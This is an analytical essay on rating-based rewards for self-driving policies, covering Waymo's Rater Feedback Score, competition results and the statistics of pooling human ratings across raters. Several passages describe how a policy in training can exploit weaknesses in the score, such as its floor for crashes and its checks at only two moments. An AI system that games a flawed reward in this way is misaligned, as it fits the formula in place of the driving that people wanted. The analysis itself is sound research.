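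The most serious risk is that the policy finds situations where the reward model is wrong. Training steers the policy toward whatever earns the most predicted reward, which may be driving that no rater ever saw. Hand-written reward formulas have this problem too. The Warwick cars drove off the screen, but the researchers could see why and block it. For reward models, the usual defences are to average the predictions of several networks and to keep asking for ratings of the policy's latest behaviour. Kharyal and colleagues also describe a penalty on high predicted rewards for unfamiliar situations, but didn't use it in their experiments.

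A developer can learn the reward for ordinary driving from ratings and set the collision penalty by hand. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for staying parked and 2 for crossing safely. If the car should set off only when it estimates the chance of a crash at less than one in a thousand, the reward for a crash has to be about −1,000, which raters could not express on a seven-point scale.

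## Scoring driving against trajectories that people have rated

Developers can also use ratings as a reward without training a network to predict them. People rate a few example trajectories in a scene, and a fixed formula scores any new trajectory by how close it is to those examples and how highly they were rated. The main driving dataset of this kind is Waymo's *WOD-E2E*, and its formula is called the Rater Feedback Score.

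### Three examples for each scene

The robotaxi company Waymo collected 4,021 20-second segments of real driving in which something unusual happens, such as a fallen scooter, a flock of birds, or a car coming the wrong way at 70 mph. Its researchers searched driving logs with rules and a language model, and people then threw out about 70% of the results. About 0.03% of the miles in the logs remained after both steps.

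Labellers first find the critical moment in a scene, when the event has become visible and the car must decide what to do. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 ways the car could drive over the next five seconds. Software groups these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and selects a varied subset, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three of them, including at least one example of good driving.

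Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. If several faults occur together, raters can take off more at their discretion.

The fixed deductions are small. A car whose only fault is a collision would score 8, and so would a car that brakes for no reason and then drives too slowly. Of the three cars that meet a child running out from between parked cars, the one that slows early keeps its 10. The one that mounts the verge probably loses 2 for legality. The one that brakes late and hits the child loses 2 for safety and 2 for reaction time, which leaves 6, the lowest score that Waymo's researchers regard as safe and feasible. The order is right, but the collision deserves a lower score, which it can only get through the raters' discretion. They presumably use that discretion,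 because many of the trajectories ranked third score below 6.

Raters can replay what other road users did next, which the car could not know. If a child stays on the pavement, a car that slowed as a precaution may lose a point for overly conservative braking. The rubric also does not score what the pedestrian felt.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many people scored each scene or how well they agreed. Each trajectory has one score, which may come from one person. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, about 24 people judged each pair of drives. If only one person scored each scene, a careless rating would be impossible to detect from the data, and the reward function would be trained on it as if it were correct.

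### From distance to score

The formula checks where a new trajectory is after 3 and 5 seconds. A rectangle called the trust region surrounds each example's position at those two times. For an example that starts at 11 m/s or faster, the region reaches 4 m ahead and behind and 1 m to either side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. It shrinks for slower examples, to half these distances below 1.4 m/s. According to Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for its public competition, the region is long because distances are hard to judge from camera images.

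Inside the region, the new trajectory gets the example's full rating. Outside it, the score falls by a factor of ten for each further region-length:

$$\text{score} = s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}, \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here s is the example's rating, Δ is the distance from the example along the road (lng) or across it (lat), and τ is how far the trust region extends in that direction.

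Suppose a scene starts with the car travelling at 12 m/s and has three example trajectories. The first brakes early and is rated 10, the second brakes later and is rated 7, and the third turns off and is too far away to matter. A new car follows the second trajectory for 3 seconds and then fails to slow down enough.

| | At 3 seconds | At 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance beyond the example rated 10 | 6 m | 19.8 m |
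| Score from that example | 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.16 | 10 × 0.1^1.75 = 0.18 |
| Distance beyond the example rated 7 | 0 m | 10.8 m |
| Score from that example | 7 | 7 × 0.1^0.5 = 2.21 |
| Higher of the two | 7 | 2.21 |

The car's score for the scene is 4.6, the average of 7 and 2.21. An average below 4 would count as 4. For the benchmark, Waymo averages the scene scores within each of 11 kinds of situation, such as roadworks or cyclists, and then averages the 11 results.

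*WOD-E2E* defines the rule this way, but other descriptions differ. The paper on the driving model *NTR* (2026) applies the floor of 4 at each moment, which would give this car 5.5. The competition page takes the score from the closest example instead of the one that gives the highest score, and applies the floor only outside the trust regions.

These differences matter most for crashes. Suppose one example stops just short of a pedestrian and is rated 10, while another brakes too late and is rated 1 because it hits the pedestrian. The second is 5 m ahead of the first at both 3 and 5 seconds. A car that copies the crash exactly is 1 m outside the good example's trust region at 3 seconds and inside it at 5 seconds. The paper's rule gives the car 5.6 and then 10, an average of 7.8, while the competition page's rule gives it 1. Examples this close together may be rare, since raters are supposed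 to pick different kinds of behaviour, but anyone using the score as a reward should check which version their code implements.

### Does the score pick good driving?

Waymo's researchers tested the Rater Feedback Score in Waymax, a traffic simulator. They made the car follow rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and measured outcomes such as collisions, leaving the road and progress. According to the supplement to *WOD-E2E*, the score picked the same best trajectory as the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average distance error, the usual measure of how far a planned trajectory strays from a recorded one.

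If each choice was among a scene's three examples, guessing would have been right 33% of the time, so 82% is a good result. But in that case the test mostly checks the raters' scores, because each example is at zero distance from itself, and it provides little evidence about how well the formula extends those scores to unrated trajectories. The simulator's measures are also rules of the kind that the researchers consider inadequate for rare situations, so the raters may have been right when they disagreed with the simulator.

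Across 19 systems entered in the competition, smaller distance errors were only weakly correlated with better Rater Feedback Scores. This supports Waymo's view that distance to one recorded drive is a poor measure when several ways of driving are acceptable.

### What Poutine's result shows

The first winner of the competition, *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), also used the competition's score as a training reward. Rowe and colleagues started from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text. They first trained it to predict trajectories, using 83 hours of ordinary Japanese driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then had it propose eight trajectories for each rated scene and trained it to favour those that scored higher than the others. They had only 479 rated scenes, because Waymo publishes ratings for its validation scenes but not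 for its 1,505 test scenes.

Waymo's researchers compare Poutine with two similar models:

| Model | Reward in the last stage of training | Driving data besides Waymo's | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Rater Feedback Score | Japanese driving | 7.986 |
| HMVLM | No reinforcement learning | None | 7.736 |
| AutoVLA | Distance error | Two other datasets | 7.556 |

They write that Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA did, mainly because its reward matched the test. The comparison cannot show this, since Poutine, AutoVLA and HMVLM also differ in their data and in the written explanations they learned from. HMVLM beat AutoVLA without using a reward.

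Rowe and colleagues' results show that the reward contributed much less than the table suggests. Their model already scored 7.91 on the test set before any reinforcement learning, so about 0.35 of its 0.43-point lead over AutoVLA came from something else. The remaining 0.08 is equivalent to raising about 20 of the 1,505 test scenes from the minimum score of 4 to a perfect 10. This gain is probably real, since the test ratings were hidden, but it is small.

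Poutine also has the lower distance error. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists errors over five seconds of 2.74 m for Poutine and 2.96 m for AutoVLA, even though AutoVLA was the model trained with distance error as its reward. Poutine therefore seems to be the better planner on either measure.

The obvious experiment is to train the same starting model twice, once with each reward. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested only the Rater Feedback Score. It retrained AutoVLA on Waymo's data alone, then used the score as the reward. On 100 rated scenes kept out of training, the model's average score rose from 6.744 to 6.787. One scene moving from 4 to 10 would raise that average by 0.06, so this gain could easily be chance.

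Lu and colleagues' own model gained far more, from 7.696 to 8.211. Most driving models have learned from one recorded drive per scene, so the trajectories they propose tend to be near copies with almost the same score, and the reward is little help in ranking them. The researchers therefore made their model propose two trajectories for each of eight manoeuvres, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. With the same number of proposals from a single manoeuvre, the best score was 7.992. They picked the best version of each model using the same 100 scenes, so all of these gains are somewhat overstated.

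### The score as a reward

A benchmark only has to rank finished systems, but a policy in training can learn to exploit weaknesses in its reward. One weakness is the floor of 4, which gives a crash rated 1 the same score as a poor drive.

Suppose that a car cannot tell from its cameras whether a gap in traffic is safe. If the gap is safe, going scores 10 and waiting scores 8, with a point off for needless braking and another for inefficiency. If it is not safe, waiting scores 10 and going ends in a crash, which scores 4 because of the floor. With p as the chance that the gap is safe, the two choices are equal when

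$$10p + 4(1-p) = 8p + 10(1-p)$$

which gives p = 0.75. Training would favour going even if slightly fewer than one attempt in four ended in a crash. Isele and colleagues' hand-written formula tolerated about one in six. If the crash kept its rating of 1, the limit would be two in eleven, so the floor accounts for part of the problem and the 10-point scale for the rest.

The floor also gives the model no direction to improve in. A trajectory that is more than about 5.6 m off an example rated 10 at 3 seconds, and more than 10.1 m off at 5 seconds, gets 4 from that example however far away it is. If all of the model's proposals are that far off, they score the same and it learns nothing from the scene. One remedy, used in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), is to add a term for distance error.

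Many of the trajectories that a car might propose are not close to any of the three examples. Even after training, about a third of the trajectories from Lu and colleagues' model fell outside every trust region. *WOD-E2E* shows a car driving fast between two examples, one that keeps its lane and one that changes lanes, and the car gets the floor score of 4. A low score is probably right in that case. But a car that avoids the child by moving into an empty opposite lane would also get 4 if none of the raters' three examples did that. The raters could not have included that manoeuvre if the motion-prediction model had never generated it.

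Under the competition page's version of the rule, a trajectory that copies an example rated 1 scores 1, while one that goes somewhere no rater considered scores 4, although it may be just as dangerous.

Lu and colleagues identify two more ways to exploit the score. It uses the car's position at only two moments, so a trajectory can wander between them without losing points. It also takes the maximum over the rated examples, so a model can learn to fit whichever well-rated example is easiest to match. For training, they checked the position at every second from 1 to 5 and replaced the maximum with a weighted average over the examples, giving higher-rated examples more weight. In their main setting, two examples rated 10 and 7 get weights of 71% and 29%. The car in the earlier table, exactly on the example rated 7 at 3 seconds and 6 m beyond the one rated 10, would score 4.3 for that moment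 instead of 7.

With both changes, their model reached 8.211 on the held-out scenes under the standard score, compared with 7.990 when they trained it on the standard score itself. The weighted average seems to account for most of the improvement, since adding more moments without it did not help.

In another run, the score on the training scenes kept rising, reaching 8.156, while the score on the held-out scenes fell. A developer who looked only at the training score would have thought the car was still improving.

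### When everyone trains on the test

The highest published test score by November 2026 appears to be 8.135, reported by Seo and Joa (2026) in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. They started with a finished driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans. Without changing that model, they used 120 of the rated scenes to train small networks that set how strongly the reasoning steers the plan. Sun and colleagues reached 8.110 with a planner that proposes 64 trajectories and picks one using a scorer trained to predict the Rater Feedback Score. The choice of plan therefore still depends on people's ratings, although they call the method pure imitation learning.

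The best result has risen by about 0.15 points from Poutine's 7.986 in well over a year, and the leading systems now learn from the same score that ranks them. Waymo hides the test ratings and accepts only six entries every 30 days, which makes it hard to tune a system to particular test scenes. Systems can still learn what the formula rewards, such as accuracy at 3 and 5 seconds. A higher score may therefore reflect partly better driving and partly a better fit to the formula, and only a different kind of test can separate the two.

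The test score of 8.135 is close to the 8.13 that Waymo's recorded human drives score on the validation scenes, but this may not be a fair comparison because the test scenes may be harder. Poutine's starting model scored 8.12 on validation and 7.91 on the test. All of these scores are for a single five-second plan in a recording, so they do not show whether a car can recover from its own mistakes.

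### Rules are still the usual reward

Most developers who use a driving score as a reward still choose a rule-based one, such as the Predictive Driver Model Score. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes such rewards as easy to compute and reproduce. In a typical example, *Focus Drive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes several plans for a scene and learns from the score of each. The Predictive Driver Model Score needs no human raters, so NAVSIM, the benchmark it comes from, can have 12,146 scenes in its main test set, whereas Waymo has published human ratings for 479 scenes.

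Rule-based scores require the current and future positions of every other road user, which are hard to record for a flock of birds. They also penalise a car for leaving the road, even if it mounts the verge to avoid a collision, when a human rater might not. And they usually cannot measure whether a car gave way at a natural moment.

Rule-based scores can also be exploited. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) tested a planner that ignores all other road users on an extended version of NAVSIM's score. The planner got 79.6, while the recorded human drives got 74.0. Rated examples would be a better check on this planner wherever a good driver has to brake for someone, because a plan that drives on would soon leave the trust region of the example that stops. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), only 0.14% of cases failed the comfort check. Because the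 check is pass-or-fail, a plan can become much jerkier without lowering its score.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* combines human ratings with rule-based scores by training one policy on three datasets. The main reward is the Rater Feedback Score on Waymo's scenes and the rule-based score on NAVSIM's. The third dataset has neither score, so the reward there is distance error alone. The Rater Feedback Score runs to 10 and the rule-based score to 1, so the developers also have to choose how much weight to give each relative to distance error.

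## What it means for two people's ratings to share a scale

Waymo's formula gives a 7 from one rater the same weight as a 7 from another, and a reward model trained on a crowd's ratings would do the same. This practice, called pooling, treats ratings from different people as measurements on one scale. It is justified only if those people share a scale, and they can fail to do so in three different ways.

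### Three pairs of pedestrians

Ana and Ben walk out in front of the same car and feel equally safe, but they use the rating scale differently. Ana gives the car 6 out of 7, while Ben gives it 4 because he thinks of 4 as a good mark and rarely goes higher.

Chloe and Dan both rate a car 3 at the start of a session. An hour later they see it again, driving exactly as before. Chloe rates it 3 again, but Dan has seen several worse cars in the meantime, so his use of the scale has drifted and he now rates it 5.

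Ewa and Femi use the rating numbers in the same way throughout. A car stops 15 metres away from each of them and waits. Ewa feels safe and gives it 6. Femi can't tell whether the car has stopped for him, feels uneasy, and gives it 3. Their ratings differ because they value different driving.

A developer could convert Ben's 4 to a 6 without losing information, but raising Femi's 3 in the same way would erase a real objection to the car. The scores alone don't show this difference, because Ben and Femi each gave a lower number than someone else did for the same behaviour.

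### Which calculations a scale allows

Scientists classify scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, set out the usual classification, which goes back to Stevens. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the numbers in the same order. An interval scale allows only multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A claim about what is measured is meaningful, in the technical sense, if it stays true after every allowed change.

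Suppose three people rate car A 3, 3 and 3, and car B 1, 2 and 5. Car A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. Relabelling the top three points of the scale, 5, 6 and 7, as 8, 9 and 10 keeps the points in the same order but raises car B's mean to 3.67, above car A's. The medians are 3 and 2 under both labellings. If the scale is interval, that relabelling is not permitted, and the permitted ones cannot change which car has the higher mean. For example, doubling every score and adding 1 gives means of 7 and 6.33.

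| Scale | Permitted change | Which median is higher | Which mean is higher | Which difference is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Meaningful | Not meaningful in general | Not meaningful |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a above 0 | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |

With an even number of raters, the median is safe on an ordinal scale only if the developer uses one of the two middle scores instead of averaging them. Pedersen and colleagues also list the geometric mean as safe, but this is wrong, because relabelling car B's 5 as 20 raises its geometric mean from 2.15 to 3.42, above car A's 3.

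Stevens concluded that the type of scale decides which statistics a researcher may use. Critics such as Lord reply that a researcher may average any numbers, wherever they came from. Both sides have a point, because the answer depends on whether the conclusion is about the scores or about the people who gave them. A rise of half a point in the average score is a fact about the scores on any scale, but concluding that people felt safer on average requires an interval scale that everyone shares. A developer who trains a car to earn a high average score is relying on that conclusion about people.

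### Judgements and cut-points

The standard way to picture a rating is the threshold model. Each person has an inner judgement x of how safe an encounter was, and a personal set of cut-points c that divide the range of possible judgements into bands. The rating is the number of the band:

$$\text{rating} = k \quad \text{when} \quad c_{k-1} < x \le c_k$$

Kharyal and colleagues assume this for a single rater when they let each rating class cover its own range of returns. With several raters, the cut-points can differ. Here are two people using a five-point scale, with invented judgements from 0 to 100:

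| Rater | Cut-points | Inner judgements of three encounters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, met worse driving | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 30, 50, 70 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Strict, met better driving | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 40, 60, 80 | 2, 3, 4 |

Nobody can distinguish these two people by their ratings, even with a hundred more ratings from each. Adding 10 to all of a person's judgements and cut-points leaves every rating unchanged, as does making any other order-preserving change to both.

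The ambiguity is a practical problem when raters take part in the scene. At Warwick, each student steered their own pedestrian and met a different series of cars, so a low score could mean that the student was strict or that the cars they met drove worse. Showing everyone the same recording removes the second explanation. If two people then give the recording 3 and 5, the difference may still come from their cut-points, as with Ana and Ben, or from their judgements, as with Ewa and Femi.

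### The argument for pooling

Anyone who averages people's scores is implicitly making an argument like this:

1. Everyone sees the same words at the ends of the scale.
2. The same words mark the same experience for everyone.
3. The steps between the ends are equal.
4. Therefore an average over people is meaningful.

Driving researchers have hardly examined this argument, but happiness researchers have debated it for decades, because governments average answers to questions such as "How happy are you, from 0 to 10?". *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) gives the most detailed defence of pooling.

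### The same words at the ends

The first premise is easy to satisfy. The Warwick students, for example, all used the same scale, from "very unsafe" to "very safe". The premise fails when people choose how many rating classes to use, as they did in Kharyal and colleagues' study.

The objection is that the words on a rating scale do little to fix its meaning. "Very unsafe" could mean the worst car in this simulator, the worst car the rater has ever met, or being run over. Plant's reply combines two ideas. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in a conversation cooperate to be understood. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York without communicating beforehand. Their most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. A rater who wants to be understood must similarly guess how everyone else will read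 the scale. Plant thinks the obvious guess is that the ends are the realistic limits of what is being rated and that the steps are equal. Raters don't need to reason this out, because people pick up such habits along with their language.

The weak point is "realistic limits", since these depend on what people compare with. Plant gives the example that the average Dutchman is about three and a half inches taller than the average Albanian, so the two probably mean different heights by "very tall". Plant expects happiness not to have this problem because people everywhere share the same biology and know the same great joys and losses.

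Driving seems to lie somewhere in between. Being hit by a car is probably the bottom of the scale for everybody. The top is less certain, because someone from a town where drivers always stop may take for granted behaviour that someone else would call very safe. Raters in a simulator also learn the range from the cars they happen to meet, and the Warwick students met different cars.

### The same experience

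To check whether people mean the same thing by the same words, a researcher needs something that everyone should rate alike. In 2004, King, Murray and colleagues suggested using anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate the imaginary person's life as well as their own, and the researcher uses the vignette ratings to put everyone's answers on a common scale.

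Plant quotes one such vignette about John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems, little spare money, and children and grandchildren who visit regularly. About 30% of Germans thought John was satisfied or very satisfied with his life, and 20% thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. The first group may be using the word "satisfied" more generously, or they may think his grandchildren make up for much of his hardship. The method assumes that people differ only in how they use the word. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) cites a related objection from Angus Deaton and others, that people may fill in the missing details from their own lives.

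A recorded drive leaves less to fill in than a paragraph about John does, but it does not remove the ambiguity, because raters can still disagree about how safe the drive was.

Benjamin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking questions unrelated to respondents' lives, such as how dark a circle is, on a slider from 0 to 100. About 3,350 paid online respondents answered 18 questions of this general kind, including some vignettes. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's. People therefore differed mainly in what the researchers call a shifter (giving higher or lower numbers throughout) and a stretcher (using more or less of the scale). On a seven-point scale, someone with a stretcher of 0.5 and a shifter of 2 would give 2.5, 4 and 5.5 where the average person gives 1, 4 and 7.

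These differences were substantial and related to demographics. Many demographic groups gave similar answers to questions with an average answer near 70, but the groups diverged on questions with an average near 55. If the same is true of driving, people may agree on how to rate good driving but disagree on how to rate mediocre driving.

Plant's main reply is that random differences between people are harmless because generous raters cancel out strict ones in a large sample. This is correct if enough people rate each drive. If people's strictness varies with a standard deviation of one point, the average of 124 people's scores for the same drive is typically off by about 0.09 points, while a single person's score is typically off by a whole point. If only one person scored each of Waymo's trajectories, there are no other scores to cancel out that person's strictness or generosity.

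Random differences between raters also have to be unrelated to what they see. If strict people mostly rate one car and lenient people another, adding more raters makes the average more precise but does not remove the bias.

### The same person an hour later

The words also have to keep their meaning for each person over time. If Dan's score for an unchanged car rises, he may feel the same as before but have moved his cut-points, which happiness researchers call rescaling. Or he may have learned how the car moves and now feel safer in front of it, which they call adaptation. Only rescaling makes his earlier and later scores incomparable, because after adaptation a given score still means the same feeling.

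Plant argues that adaptation explains most such changes in life satisfaction. People's scores return fully to their earlier level after marriage or bereavement, but only partly after losing a job or becoming disabled. If people rescaled after every event, their scores should recover fully after all of them. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because people may rescale more after some events than after others.

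A more direct check comes from a survey that asked people to rate their life satisfaction now and a year ago, and to say whether their life had got better or worse. About 6,000 of 75,000 people gave ratings that contradicted what they said about the change. The economist Caspar Kaiser calculated how the survey's main findings would change if rescaling caused all these contradictions. According to Plant, none changed direction, including the link between unemployment and low satisfaction.

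Benjamin and colleagues questioned people again, typically seven weeks later. Nearly 90% of the variation in how much of the scale people used (their "stretchers") was stable, but only about half of the variation in how generous they were (their "shifters") was. Generosity therefore seems to depend partly on the day. Rating forty strange cars in one session could plausibly move someone's cut-points faster than seven weeks of ordinary life.

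### Equal steps

The strongest attack on averages comes from Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*. It works even if everybody uses the scale in exactly the same way, as Bond and Lang stressed in a 2015 talk. Suppose a large group rates two cars on a three-point scale (the percentages are invented):

| | Unsafe | Neutral | Safe | Average, scored 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
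| Car A | 16% | 47% | 37% | 2.21 |
| Car B | 10% | 66% | 24% | 2.14 |

Car A's share of "safe" ratings is 13 percentage points higher than car B's, and its share of "unsafe" ratings is 6 points higher. Car A therefore has the higher average only if the step from unsafe to neutral is less than 13/6, or about 2.2, times the step from neutral to safe. If the lower step is three times as large, car B has the higher average. If car A had more "safe" ratings and fewer "unsafe" ones, it would have the higher average under any numbering that kept the three ratings in order.

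In general, when two groups' ratings are spread out differently, some order-preserving change to the scale reverses the ranking of their means. If the hidden judgements follow bell curves, as is usually assumed, the ranking is secure only when both curves have exactly the same variance, which hardly ever happens. Bond and Lang could reverse the standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research with changes they considered plausible. Their tests also rejected the assumption that people all turn feelings into answers in the same way.

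Relabelling the points does not solve the whole problem. In an article from Purdue University (2019), Bond adds that each category is broad and can hide differences in intensity. On a driving scale, this is worst at the lowest point, where a near miss and a collision may get the same score.

Plant replies that Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used the scale very unevenly, but not that people do so. The evidence Plant collects suggests that people use scales fairly evenly. When people marked their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", the marks rose in an almost straight line with their measured height. When people placed labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000, they spaced them roughly equally.

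Kaiser and Lepinteur give the most thorough reply so far in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026). In experiments, they found that most people use response scales evenly or nearly so. They then reran the analyses in more than 80 economics papers to see how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn each result. They measure unevenness by the standard deviation of the step sizes, divided by its largest possible value. Equal steps score 0, and a scale on which a single step covers the whole range scores 1. Reversing the ranking of cars A and B requires a score of about 0.37.

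About a quarter of the published wellbeing results could change direction if the steps between ratings were uneven by a plausible amount, and about 60% could if the data were purely ordinal. Results with very strong statistical support mostly kept their direction, while those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were easily reversed. Rankings of medians avoid this problem only if the uneven steps are the same for everyone.

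This is reassuring about the direction of effects, but Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that the relative sizes of effects are unreliable. For example, the amount of income that would make up for losing a job changed greatly under mild unevenness. Training a car depends on this kind of comparison, between many smooth crossings and one frightening one.

Crashes create a further difficulty that happiness researchers don't face. Under the hand-set crash penalty, a crash is worth −1,000, staying parked 1 and a safe crossing 2. If raters used a seven-point scale with equal steps, with a crash at 1 and a safe crossing at 7, the parked car would get 6.99. A score of 4 would mean the drive was as bad as an even chance of being run over, which no rater intends. Either the steps are very unequal when crashes are on the scale, with an unevenness score of 0.998 for these three outcomes, or people are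 rating how safe they felt, which need not be proportional to how hard the car should try to avoid the outcome. In both cases, averaging the scores gives the wrong trade-off.

### Do the raw numbers predict anything?

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defend raw scores by testing how well they predict behaviour, without trying to establish what each person feels. They used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia, and checked whether a satisfaction score predicted what the person did a year later, such as moving house, separating from a partner or changing jobs. In nine of 12 comparisons, the single score predicted better than a set of facts about income, education, family and work. The margin was sometimes tiny, as for moving house in Germany, where the score explained 9.1% of the variation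 and the set of facts 8.9%. The chance of leaving a home, partner or job also fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose.

Pedersen and colleagues object that prediction is not measurement. The number of Beach Boys records people have bought would predict arthritis, because it is related to age, but it doesn't measure health. The comparison is a little unfair, since dissatisfaction with a job is an obvious reason for leaving it. But the results leave open whether different people's ratings can be pooled. Kaiser and Oswald's main analyses adjust for each person's own average, so they show that someone who drops from 6 to 4 is more likely to leave, but not that one person's 4 matches another's. A straight line between scores and actions shows that the steps between scores are equal only if people's actions also change evenly with their feelings.

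The equivalent for driving would be that pedestrians who give a car low scores also hold back from crossing in front of it. Fox and Ludvig looked for a link of this kind at Warwick and found none. This is weak evidence against the ratings, because the study used cartoon cars, which gave participants no reason to hold back. Still, the best argument for trusting raw happiness scores can't yet be made for ratings of driving.

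### What an average leaves out

Suppose the whole argument succeeds, and Ewa and Femi share an interval scale. Ewa gives the car that stops 15 metres away a 6 and Femi gives it a 3, for an average of 4.5. Another car that both find middling could get a 4 and a 5, which also average 4.5. Plant rightly says that such disagreement does not threaten the scale, since people can feel differently and still report their feelings on the same scale. But a developer who trains on the average treats the two cars as equally good, even though the first unsettles Femi and the second frightens neither of them.

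When people do not share a scale, averaging also gives more influence to those who use its extremes. If one person rates two cars 7 and 1, and two others each rate them 4 and 5, the first car has the higher mean, 5 against 3.67, even though two of the three people preferred the second. That could be fair if the first person feels more strongly, but not if she just tends to give extreme ratings.

### What the Warwick result needs

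Fox and Ludvig write that their safety scores may not be comparable between participants, because the same neutral behaviour could fall at a different point on each person's scale. They treat each student's scores as a personal baseline to improve on, then assess improvement across the whole group, whose median rose from −1.33 to −0.66 over the first ten trials.

Fox and Ludvig's result depends on much weaker assumptions than the full argument for pooling. *The comparability of subjective scales* separates two things that people's scales can share. Scales have equal units if a one-point rise means the same for everyone, and equal levels if a given score, such as 5, means the same for everyone. Comparing changes requires only equal units, while comparing one group's average with another's also requires equal levels. To show that most students gave a higher score on the tenth trial than on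 the first, Fox and Ludvig need only the order of each student's own ratings and the assumption that no student's cut-points moved between those trials.

However, medians over all the students are not quite the right evidence for this. If three students scored the first car −2, 0 and 3, and the tenth car 2, −1 and 1, the median would rise from 0 to 1 even though two of the three gave the tenth car a lower score. Counting the students whose own score rose would avoid the problem. The significance test may have compared each student with themselves, since the 123 printed beside its result is one less than the number of students, but Fox and Ludvig don't say so.

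Averaging each student's three scores before taking medians assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. A student who gives −3, 0 and 0 gets the same average as one who gives −1 three times. Testing the three scores separately would remove that assumption.

The assumption that the cut-points stayed fixed is the hardest to defend. On the first trial, the students scored a car without knowing how good or bad the others would be. By the tenth trial they had seen nine more encounters, and "very unsafe" may have come to mean something worse. This effect would be strongest right after the first trial, when the scores jumped. The repeated base car could show that the students had changed, but not whether they were using the scale differently or felt safer.

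Fox and Ludvig also call −1.33 poor and −0.66 moderate, which requires the stronger assumption that a given score stands for the same level of safety for everyone. But the middle of the scale had no label, so a student could have used −1 for a car that seemed perfectly acceptable.

The rule that picks the next car also conflicts with their caution about comparing participants, because it turns a −2 into the same parameter for every student, whether that student is strict or frightened. Averaging each car's scores over all the students to find the best car would therefore give badly distorted results. Suppose all the cars drive equally well, but half the students give +2 to everything and the other half −2. After the first trial of each block, the lenient students mostly meet the car with parameters 2, 2 and 2, and the strict ones the car with −2, −2 and −2. The two cars' average scores end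 up four points apart, and recruiting more students would not narrow the gap. Only the base car and the cars in the seventh trials avoid this bias, because the students met them whatever scores they had given.

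## Ways of combining ratings from different people

Three pedestrians each meet a slow, a medium and a fast car and rate the safety of all three from −3 to 3:

| Rater | Slow car | Medium car | Fast car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Suppose A prefers a slow car, B and C prefer a fast one, and A's scores are spread widely enough that the slow car has the higher raw average. B and C may dislike the slow car because they can't tell whether it is about to stop. If a developer rescales each person's scores to the same spread before averaging, the fast car wins by 0.41 to −0.41. The developer can't tell from the scores whether A feels more strongly than B and C or only uses bigger numbers.

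### Averages, baselines and spread

Raw averaging adds up the scores for a drive d and divides by the number of raters m:

$$\bar s(d) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i(d)$$

It assumes that one point is worth the same from everyone.

Subtracting each person's baseline, usually their mean score, is meant to remove the difference between generous and strict raters:

$$s_i'(d) = s_i(d) - \bar s_i$$

A, B and C each average 0, so subtracting each person's mean leaves their scores unchanged and the slow car still ranks first. This step can never change the ranking when everyone has rated the same drives, because it shifts every drive's average by the same amount. It matters when people have rated different drives, as at Warwick, but then it assumes that everyone rated equally good ones. Suppose B is two points more generous than in the table and never rates the slow car. He gives the medium car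 2 and the fast car 3, for a mean of 2.5. Subtracting that mean removes his two points of generosity, plus half a point that he gave because he rated only the cars he likes better.

Equalising spread goes further and divides by each person's standard deviation σ, which measures how widely their scores vary:

$$z_i(d) = \frac{s_i(d) - \bar s_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A's standard deviation is 2.45, while B's and C's are 0.82, so standardising turns each person's ratings into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The fast car wins because B and C prefer it and A doesn't. This assumes that everyone's feelings about these cars vary by the same amount. If the fast car terrifies A while B and C only mildly prefer it, standardising removes that difference, which is the most important fact in the table.

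The spread also depends on which other drives people rate. Suppose three drives that end in a crash are added, and all three people rate each of them −3. B's and C's scores now vary mostly because of the crashes, so rescaling shrinks their small preference between the slow and fast cars. The slow car wins by 0.86 to 0.82, although nobody has changed their mind about either car.

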